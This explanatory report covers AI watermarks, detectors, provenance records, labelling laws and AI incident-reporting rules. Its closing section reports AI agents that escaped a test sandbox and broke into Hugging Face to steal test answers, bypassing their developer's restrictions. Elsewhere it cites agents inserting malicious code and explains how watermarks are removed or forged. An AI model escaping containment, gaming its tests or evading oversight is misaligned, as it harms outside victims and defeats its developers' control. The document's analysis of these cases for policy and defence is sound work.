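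No redesign of that kind would help people who cannot safely sign anything. If most genuine images had records, viewers would start to distrust those without one, and an anonymous witness would have to choose between being identifiable and being doubted. Applying the rate for images in general would also overstate the chance that such a witness's video was fake. Suppose nine in ten genuine images had a record, but only one in five genuine videos from anonymous sources did. A missing record should then multiply the odds that an anonymous video is fake by 1.25, but an editor who used the general rate would multiply them by ten.

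## What watermarks, fingerprints and AI-content detectors establish

Most pictures reach the newspaper editor without a provenance record, so she has to look for other evidence. She may find a watermark, which the AI system embedded when it generated the picture. She may find that the picture's *fingerprint*, a short code that software computes from the finished file without changing it, matches one on a stored list. Or she can use an *AI-content detector*, which estimates from the content alone whether an AI system made the picture.

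### A text watermark as a statistical test

Text watermarks are easiest to explain with the scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), although companies now use later ones. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount.

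In their main tests, that amount multiplies a green token's odds against the red ones by about 7.4. If one green word and one red word are equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50 to 88 percent. If a red word has a 99.9 percent chance, the chance of a green one rises only from 0.1 to 0.7 percent. The watermark therefore hardly affects predictable text, which also makes it hard to detect there.

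Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test statistic is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)),

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the green share of the vocabulary. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should use about gT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance departures from that number.

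In a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens. If the editor's software counts 130, z is 30/√50, or 4.24, and a text written without the lists would score at least that high about once in 90,000 times. If someone then edits the text and only 115 green tokens remain, z falls to 2.12. Chance produces a score at least that high about once in 59 times, so a tester who checked 3,000 human essays at that threshold would wrongly flag about 50.

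Shortening the text has a similar effect. A 50-token excerpt with the same 65 percent of green tokens also scores only 2.12. If a writer pastes the 200 marked tokens into 1,800 of her own, the expected score for the whole document is 1.34, which is within the normal range for unmarked text.

The figure of 1 in 90,000 comes from approximating the count of green tokens with a normal curve. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that, for texts of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary green, this approximation makes false positives look rarer than they are. An exact calculation that treats each token as a fair coin toss gives about 1 in 75,000. According to *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025), that result is exact only if the software colours each word independently. The 2023 scheme instead fixes the size of the green list.

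Repetition can cause much larger errors. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair appears. In an extreme case, a person writes a 200-token text in which that pair appears 60 times. Half of the other 140 tokens are green by chance, which makes 130 green tokens and a z-score of 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated sequence only once.

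With a threshold of z = 4, which gives about three false positives in 100,000, a watermark detector caught 98.4 percent of 500 watermarked news-style texts of 200 tokens each. The texts it missed were mostly predictable passages, often human writing that the model had memorized.

### What Claude's watermark can show

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text runs a tournament between candidate tokens. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine the winner. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether they match the key more closely than would be expected by chance.

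A detected mark means Claude was probably involved at some point. The test cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. If a journalist writes an article in Spanish and Claude translates it, the English version carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word. The reporting and the argument are still the journalist's. If Claude only corrects her grammar, there may be too few changes to detect. The test will not detect text from another company's model, because that company has a different key.

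Few people can run the test. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the text detector as a private preview for eligible organisations, including media and fact-checkers, and some businesses. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that AI labs tightly control their detectors and keys.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examines how much an outsider can learn about a watermark without its key. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1 has a watermark, but a published test failed to find one in any of ten configurations. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a token unmarked if the sequence before it has already occurred, and the test asks the model to copy a sequence from the prompt. Desyatirikov showed on an open model that the test misses an active watermark if the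 software counts sequences in the prompt as already used. Whether Anthropic's software works this way is unknown.

Redesigned tests produced false positives instead. One detected a watermark on an open model that had none, and another detected one on Claude Haiku 4.5 while Anthropic still listed that model as unmarked. Desyatirikov's final design found a strong effect on Fable and none on two related Claude models. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. When Anthropic later began marking the two related models, one of them showed an effect of the same size. This favours the watermark as the explanation, although an open model without a watermark had also shown an effect that large.

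### Watermarks in images and sound

Google also uses SynthID for images, audio and video. By May 2026 it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). OpenAI adopted SynthID for images that month and for audio in July, and in October it announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

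Google and OpenAI share a technology, but their public checkers cover different content. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that its SynthID check looks for output from Google's own models, and OpenAI's tool covers only OpenAI's. An editor who checks a picture with one tool and finds nothing has learned little about whether the other company's model made it. OpenAI's tool gives no firm conclusion when it finds no signal, even about OpenAI's own products.

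A result may also apply to only part of a file. Google gives the example of a video with SynthID in the audio from the 10-second mark to the 20-second mark and none in the visuals. Such a video could be real footage of a flood with ten seconds of synthetic commentary.

The statistics for image watermarks resemble those for text. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's Pixel Seal, which hides 256 bits in an image. Its detector reads 256 bits from the pixels and counts how many match the expected pattern. An unmarked image should match on about half of them by chance, and the researchers counted a watermark as present above 75 percent, or 192 bits. Putting T = 256, g = 0.5 and G = 192 into the formula for z gives a score of 8. If the bits behave like independent coin tosses, fewer than one in a trillion unmarked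 images would score that high by chance.

Every marked image matched on at least 97 percent of its bits, and on at least 90 percent after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. None of the 500 unmarked images crossed the detection threshold, but that result alone only puts the false-positive rate below about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The claimed rate of one in a trillion depends on the assumption that each bit of an unmarked image matches by chance, like an independent coin toss.

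### Fingerprints

A fingerprint for finding near-copies, or *soft hash*, has to stay the same or nearly the same after small changes, unlike the hash in a signed provenance record. Software typically reduces a picture to a coarse version and computes a short code from that, so a smaller or more compressed copy still produces the same code or a similar one.

A match shows that a file closely resembles something on the list. Any further conclusion depends on knowing what the list contains. Platforms use Microsoft's PhotoDNA to find copies of known child abuse images, and Google's Content ID to find copyrighted material. If Larkfield stored a fingerprint of every video that Wren made, the editor could check whether the flood video resembles one of them. If there is no match, the video may be genuine, may come from another company's model, or may be a Wren video that someone has changed too much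 to match.

False matches become more likely as the list grows. If a new picture has a one-in-a-billion chance of accidentally matching a given entry, then with 100 million entries, nearly one new picture in ten would falsely match something. Young and colleagues note that human review of matches adds to the cost, because the company has to store something for the reviewer to look at. Even a correct match can mislead, because a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

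### Detectors and base rates

Companies train detectors on human and AI-made content to recognise typical differences, such as frequently used phrases and sentence patterns in text. The method works even if the generator added no watermark, but human and AI writing can be alike. OpenAI shelved its own text detector in 2023 because of low accuracy, as Information Age recounts.

Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95 percent accurate on images and videos from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. They cite research in which more than 30 percent of the images that off-the-shelf detectors flagged on difficult tests were genuine. In other studies, attackers reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70 percent, and in some cases below 30 percent.

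The strength of a detector's flag as evidence also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are AI-made. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI-made items and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, and 5 percent of all items are AI-made. Out of 10,000 items, it correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 190, so about 71 percent of the flagged items are AI-made. If the flagged item is a photograph, an editor has good reason to call the photographer, but not to accuse him of fraud.

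The table compares this detector with a watermark test that has the error rates Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported. In each row, 5 percent of items are AI-made.

| Check | Flagged items that are AI-made | Unflagged items that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, nobody evading it | 71% | 0.3% |
| Detector that catches only 30% because of evasion | 44% | 3.6% |
| Watermark test, all AI-made items marked | Over 99% | 0.1% |
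| Watermark test, 40% of AI-made items marked | Over 99% | 3.1% |

When only 40 percent of AI-made items have a watermark, a positive result is still strong evidence, but a negative one lowers the chance that an item is AI-made only from 5 percent to 3.1 percent. Evasion makes the detector's positive results less reliable than it makes the watermark's, because the detector continues to raise false alarms while its correct ones become rarer.

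Young and colleagues see detectors as the main defence against deliberate misuse of open-source models. But they argue that as detectors improve, people trust them more, so the remaining mistakes do more harm, especially when a detector misses a fake.

### Removal, forgery and unmarked models

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how hard it is to edit out a mark under a strict version of their scheme, in which the model never uses a red token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can create at most 400 red ones, since each change also alters the list for the next token, and the score is still 6.3. To remove the mark completely, the attacker would have to change about a quarter of the text.

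That is a lot of work to do by hand, but not if another model rewrites the whole text. Young and colleagues note that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing, and that researchers have removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly with little loss of quality. A determined forger can therefore often remove the watermark, while a casual user who copies and pastes will usually leave it in place.

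The reverse problem is forgery, where someone puts an AI watermark on genuine content to discredit it. The statistical test doesn't protect against this, because a high score only rules out chance as the explanation for the pattern, and a forger creates the pattern on purpose. Ordinary use can also leave a real mark on human work, as with the translated article. If one human-made item in 1,000 carries a mark for either reason, the rate of wrong "AI-made" verdicts is about 90 times the 1 in 90,000 that the formula gives.

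One reason to restrict access to watermark detectors is that attackers could use them to learn how to remove or forge watermarks. An attacker who can query a detector without limit can keep adjusting a file and checking the result until they understand the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as using several watermarks or separate keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. Public access helps the editor, but it can make the detector's results less reliable.

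Many generators add no usable mark. Nemecek and colleagues cite *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), a survey in which only 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. Users of open models can often switch the watermark off. Nemecek and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion XL to keep its built-in mark from interfering with their experiment.

### Microsoft's study of combined signals

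Each method fails in its own way, so it makes sense to use several together. Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude if a company signed its images online and also gave each one a watermark and a stored fingerprint, both linked to a copy of its provenance record. They listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce, of which only 20 justify high confidence. In those 20, either the file has a valid record whose hash matches, or the record is missing but a watermark leads to a stored copy of the record whose hash matches the file.

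| Record in the file | Watermark | Fingerprint | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, hash matches | Not needed | Not needed | High confidence |
| Missing | Leads to a stored record, hash matches | Not needed | High confidence |
| Missing | Leads to a stored record, hash does not match | Matches an entry, hash does not match | Someone has modified the file; low confidence |
| Missing | Not found | Matches an entry | Possible match at the lowest confidence; a person should review it |
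| Missing | Not found | No match | No conclusion about origin |

Both routes to high confidence depend on the hash, and the watermark only helps to find the record. If the editor receives a screenshot of a Wren image, the watermark may survive, but the hash will not match. She has decent evidence that Wren was involved, but Young and colleagues would not count it as high confidence, because someone could have altered the picture or copied the watermark from another image. They advise public checking tools to consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic experts.

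"High confidence" here means that the file is identical to the one somebody signed and that the signer's statements are unchanged. Young and colleagues vouch for the truth of those statements only when Microsoft itself generated and signed the content online. A few months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA's revocation checks are weak, which affects both routes. Young and colleagues expect most checks to be inconclusive until C2PA is more widespread.

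### When the record and the watermark disagree

Nemecek and colleagues showed in March 2026 that a picture can have both an intact signed record of human editing and a watermark that identifies it as AI-made. They generated 500 images, added the Pixel Seal watermark, and signed each image twice, with a different record each time. The accurate record listed an AI model as the image's creator. The misleading one listed human edits in a photo program and omitted the AI-origin field, which is optional under the C2PA standard. They did not have to forge a signature or break any cryptography.

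When the researchers uploaded an image with the misleading record to the public Content Credentials checker, it displayed the image as human-edited. The only warning it showed was that the certificate's issuer was unrecognised, because the researchers had issued the certificate themselves. They expect a certificate from a trusted authority would remove this warning, but they did not test it.

Microsoft's procedure might not catch the contradiction. Young and colleagues write that there is no need to check the watermark once a record is valid and its hash matches. That is reasonable for checking whether the record is intact, but the editor wants to know whether the picture shows a real flood. For her, the watermark is important evidence even when the record passes every check.

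Nemecek and colleagues propose comparing an image's watermark with its provenance record. Their joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 2,000 with misleading records. Favorable test conditions helped, because the researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, used one especially robust watermark and tested only mild changes to the images. If an attacker removes the watermark first, the joint check will find only a valid record and classify the image as authentic. The researchers acknowledge that this failure is arguably more dangerous than a contradiction between the watermark and the record.

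They call an image with contradictory signals an "authenticated fake". The label fits their test set because they made every image with AI. Elsewhere, the same signals could come from a genuine photograph with an accurate camera record and a forged watermark. The contradiction shows that at least one signal is misleading or incomplete, but not which one. The editor would have to ask the photographer for the original file or for other pictures from the same street.

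The researchers also suggest that C2PA could require editing programs to check for a watermark before they sign a new record. This would stop a compliant program from signing an AI-made image as human work by mistake, if it could read the watermark. Google and OpenAI each run a checker for their own output, so an editing program would need access to every major company's detector.

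## What labelling laws ask for and what a label tells an authority

Companies used to decide largely for themselves whether to mark AI output. China, the European Union and California now require it by law, but their laws differ on who must add the mark, whether it must be visible, and whether anyone must help the public check for it.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Services that generate content; users must declare it when they post | Providers of generative systems; deployers for deepfakes and some text | Anyone who produces a generative system open to the public in the state |
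| Kind of mark | Hidden data in the file, plus a visible label where content could mislead | Machine-readable mark from the provider, visible label from the deployer | Hidden mark |
| Text included | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free public detector | No duty | No express duty in the Act | Each provider, for its own content |
| Start | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026; wider since 30 September |
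| Penalty | Set by other laws | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

### The duties and their dates

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides marking and labelling duties between providers and deployers. The provider, which puts a system on the market, must mark its output in a machine-readable form. The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains. If an advertising agency uses Wren to make a deepfake of an actor, Larkfield is responsible for the machine-readable mark and the agency for the visible label.

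These duties began on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking.

A voluntary code of practice, final since June, sets out how to comply. It generally calls for providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. But according to the July regulation, such codes give no presumption of conformity, so an authority could still find that a company following the code has broken the law.

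California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, and the state rewrote it about eight weeks later through Senate Bill 1000. The earlier version covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) points out that the new version drops this threshold, so even a very small start-up now has the same marking duty as Google.

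The bill requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio "to the extent it is technically feasible" (text published by CalMatters, 2026). The mark must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Since researchers have removed image watermarks almost perfectly, what the bill requires in practice will depend largely on how courts interpret "technically feasible".

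Californian providers must also offer a free tool that checks a file or a link for signs that their own system produced the content. They may restrict access to prevent misuse, which gives them some scope to stop attackers from using the tool to learn how to defeat it.

At $5,000 a day, one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. This could ruin a start-up but would be a negligible expense for a frontier developer. The maximum EU fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

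Other Californian duties start later, under a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025). From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in widely adopted formats, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip it. Websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer a system that fails to mark its output. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must set devices first produced for sale from 2028 to embed marks in what they record by default.

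China already places such duties on platforms, under labelling measures that the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued in March 2025. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files (the descriptive data stored with them) and label a post as AI-generated if they find a mark there. If they find no mark but the user declares the content synthetic, they label it "possibly" AI-generated. If platforms themselves detect traces of generation, they use the label "suspected". These grades give viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is. The measures set no fines of their own, and the agencies punish violations under existing laws.

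### What compliance shows

An authority can test marking more easily than most claims about AI. It could have Wren make 299 videos, with the settings and export formats customers use, and check each one for a mark. If all 299 have one, fewer than 1 percent of the videos Wren makes in those conditions are unmarked, at 95 percent confidence. That is good evidence that Larkfield marks what its system produces.

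The number of marked uploads is not evidence of how much AI content circulates without a mark. Suppose a platform finds marks on 6 percent of its uploads, all of them correct. If 90 percent of AI-made uploads still have a mark when they arrive, just under 7 percent of all uploads are AI-made. If only 40 percent still have one, 15 percent of all uploads are AI-made. The platform cannot tell from its count of marks which of these rates is right.

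Marking is also no evidence that a model is safe. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that Article 50 applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk. The July regulation postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. A company could therefore sell a chatbot that interviews job applicants and comply fully with the transparency rules more than a year before it has to meet the Act's risk-management requirements for that system.

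Marked content can still be illegal. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems from which such output is foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A mark on an illegal image would not help the provider's defence, but investigators could use it to identify which system to test.

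### How many marks reach a viewer

A mark informs a viewer only if a generator adds it, the platform keeps or displays it, and the viewer notices and understands it. If nine in ten AI-made videos had a mark, platforms displayed half of those marks, and half of viewers noticed them, viewers would on average learn the origin of fewer than one in four AI-made videos.

The 2025 survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent of AI image generators predates the European and Californian duties. It is a baseline for judging whether the laws change anything, but does not measure compliance with them. A survey from autumn 2026 would have a similar problem in the EU, because providers of older systems still had until December to comply.

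Platforms have a poor record of passing provenance information on to users. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that it was not real. Seven failures out of eight strongly suggest that platforms did not reliably pass on this information at the time, though one video cannot establish how often they fail.

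California's platform rules should improve this from January, but they prohibit only *knowing* removal of provenance data and cover only data in widely adopted formats. A platform might therefore have no duty to look for a watermark that only its maker can read, even though such a watermark may survive an upload better than a signed record does.

In two survey experiments published in 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on more than 7,500 Americans. Every label reduced people's belief in the claims they saw. Labels that only identified the content as AI-made had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with a post. Because the participants were answering a survey, the experiments are better evidence of how people interpret a label than of whether they would notice one while scrolling.

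Lower belief is not always an improvement, since an accurate public-health video made with Wren could lose credibility along with a hoax. Young and colleagues find general confusion about the purpose and limits of these marks. They urge regulators who require visible marks to support one standard design that people worldwide would interpret the same way. In California, Senate Bill 1000 dropped the duty to offer users the option of a visible mark, so viewers there will depend mostly on what platforms choose to display.

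### Tracing a file to a system, a company or a person

Provenance can help an authority even if no viewer looks at it. Suppose the police receive a video in which a fake bank manager asks customers for their passwords. They may want to know which model made the video, which company ran the model, or who typed the request, and each question requires different evidence.

A Californian mark answers the first question directly because it includes the system's name and version. If Wren 2 made the video and Larkfield has since released Wren 3, investigators know which version to test and whether a later fix could have prevented the problem. Someone may have copied the mark from another video, but if Larkfield keeps a record of each output, it can look up the mark's unique identifier and check whether it belongs to this video.

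The mark also names the provider, but another company may have run the system. Larkfield might license Wren to a video-editing service, whose customers never deal with Larkfield. Under Senate Bill 1000, if Larkfield knows that the service has changed Wren so that it no longer marks its output properly, Larkfield has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The service then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the service does neither, Larkfield must report it to the state's Attorney General. But Larkfield has no duty to monitor its licensees, so somebody else has to notice the problem first. If the model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware may have run it, and the provider may have no record of who did.

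Identifying a person is harder, and the Californian law deliberately limits it. The free tool may not display personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed. Larkfield could still connect the unique identifier to a customer's account if it stores the two together, but the marking rules do not require it to. Even then, the account may not show who made the file, since people share accounts and criminals steal them.

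China's measures go further when a user asks a service for content without a visible label. The service may agree, but it must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. Authorities can use these records to trace a person in the cases where viewers get the least information. They could also use them to find a satirist or a dissident, the danger that WITNESS raised about provenance records.

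The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has substantial powers to obtain information beyond what a mark contains. It supervises most systems that, like Wren, are built on a general-purpose model by the same company. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve data. It can also impose a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to cooperate. But it may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the police cannot generally rely on these powers to identify the author of a video.

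### Tracing an action to an AI agent

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, can do harm without producing any file to mark. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, describes agents that broke out of test environments and infiltrated other companies, and agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The public learned of recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI developers, government evaluators and companies that the agents had breached. The brief recommends that governments require more reliable *agent attribution*, which means tracing an action to the agent that performed it.

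The payroll incident shows why this can be difficult. The accountancy firm's database recorded a change at 14:02 from an account that both Wren and the clerks used, and the entry would look the same whoever had made it. If the firm had given Wren its own account, the database log would have shown whether Wren or a clerk made the change. Without separate accounts, someone has to compare the log with Larkfield's record of the commands Wren sent and find one that matches the change in time and content.

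Outside victims have less information. A hospital whose network an agent has entered may see only traffic from a rented server. If agents attached a signed identifier to their requests, the hospital could contact the right developer immediately. The developer would not have to search all its records for a victim it may not know about, as Anthropic did when it scanned about 481 million transcripts. These identifiers would work best for accidents, because a criminal would remove them. An agent that had escaped its test environment might also act through software that never adds them. Without an identifier, investigators would need the developer's logs, which do not exist if a criminal runs an open model on private hardware.

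Attributing an action to a model does not settle who is responsible for it. Suppose Wren changed the live database. Larkfield built the agent, the accountancy firm gave it access, and an employee wrote the instructions. Determining whether Wren exceeded its instructions or followed careless ones requires both the instructions and the log.

### Marks and people who avoid them

The main objection to labelling laws is that they bind only the people who comply. A fraudster can use an unmarked open model or strip the mark from a video. California's rule for download sites will make unmarked models somewhat harder to find, but it won't remove the copies people already have.

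Defenders of the laws can reply that marking most ordinary AI output still narrows the search for harmful deceptions. Suppose a platform reviews 10,000 popular videos, of which 4,000 are AI-made, and 100 of those 4,000 are harmful deceptions. Without marks, a detector that catches 95 percent of AI-made videos and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would flag 3,920 videos. About 95 of them, or one in 41, would be harmful deceptions.

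Now suppose 3,600 of the AI-made videos have marks, including 20 of the deceptions. The platform can label those 3,600 and trace any that draw complaints. Among the remaining 6,400 videos, the detector flags 500, of which 76 are deceptions, or about one in seven. Reviewers then have far fewer videos to check, and a much larger share of them are deceptions.

The benefit depends on a high share of AI-made videos carrying marks. If only 1,600 of them had marks, the detector would still flag 2,400 of the rest. Determined misusers also remain hard to catch. If the people behind the 80 unmarked deceptions also try to evade the detector, and it catches only 30 percent of their videos, reviewers will see 24 and miss 56.

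The people behind those 56 videos may gain from the law. AI-made videos are 40 percent of the platform's popular videos, so without labels viewers have reason to doubt any of them. Once 3,600 are labelled, only about 6 percent of the unlabelled ones are AI-made, so viewers have good reason to trust any unlabelled video more, including the fraudster's. Authorities that promote labels therefore need to tell people that an unlabelled video may still be fake.

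## Which events count as AI incidents, and who must report them

Investigators can trace the payroll error to Wren only if someone tells them about it. In the invented case, Larkfield sent an account of the error to a state office, though California's law would not have required it to. Most legal definitions of an incident require much more harm than 300 wrong payments.

### What each definition covers

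California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text of the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
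- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. It depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer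 or user.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has nothing like California's deception clause, but its threshold for harm is much lower. One serious illness is enough, and a hiring system that unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could cause a serious incident without injuring anybody.

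Two articles of the Act require providers to report incidents that meet this definition. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

US federal agencies took a different approach in October 2026, in voluntary guidance that uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an *SI control incident* as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, and they serve to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify without causing harm or affecting anyone outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not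 become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The payroll error fits the definition of a control incident, because nobody had told Wren to change the live database.

The federal definition is narrower than the others in one respect, because it counts an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and Wren obeys them, the agencies would not treat this as the primary cause of a control incident, however much damage Wren does. The state and EU definitions can cover harm that people deliberately cause with a model.

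| | Three state laws | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 | US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Control incident or near-miss |
| Actual harm needed | Yes, except under the deception clause | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | No |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems | Mainly organisations that train or test highly capable agents |
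| Main recipient | In California, the Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office | National market surveillance authorities | Affected parties, government and the public |
| Deadline | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois: 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Voluntary |

### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

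*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the start of 2027. California's has applied since January 2026. Its 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that notices at once.

An incident report in California can be very short. The official form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

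The EU expects much more. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet Article 55, and the European Commission considers it an adequate way to show compliance. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines for a first report:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
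- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules

The first report covers the chain of events, the harm, the evidence of the model's involvement and the company's response. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The final report must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns the provider has noticed, such as earlier near misses. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss as background to a serious incident, but a near miss alone does not trigger a report under the code.

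The start date for Article 73 is less certain. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026, and the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. The amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, on monitoring systems after they go on sale, so the postponement may not cover it. But the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, and it may have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. This uncertainty does not affect Article 55, which covers general-purpose models.

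Incident reports filed in California are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that omits company names. Readers may learn from it that a certain type of incident occurred, but not which model was involved.

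In California, failing to report can cost a company up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report. In the EU, fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

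On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability internally, in an isolated environment without internet access, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents reached the internet anyway and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena call this the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public.

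KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If the event was reportable in California, the 15 days to report it would have started only then.

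Arnold and Llerena test the event against the state definition one element at a time. The event caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so it could qualify only under the deception clause, and every element of that clause must be present.

The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. They may have been deceiving OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

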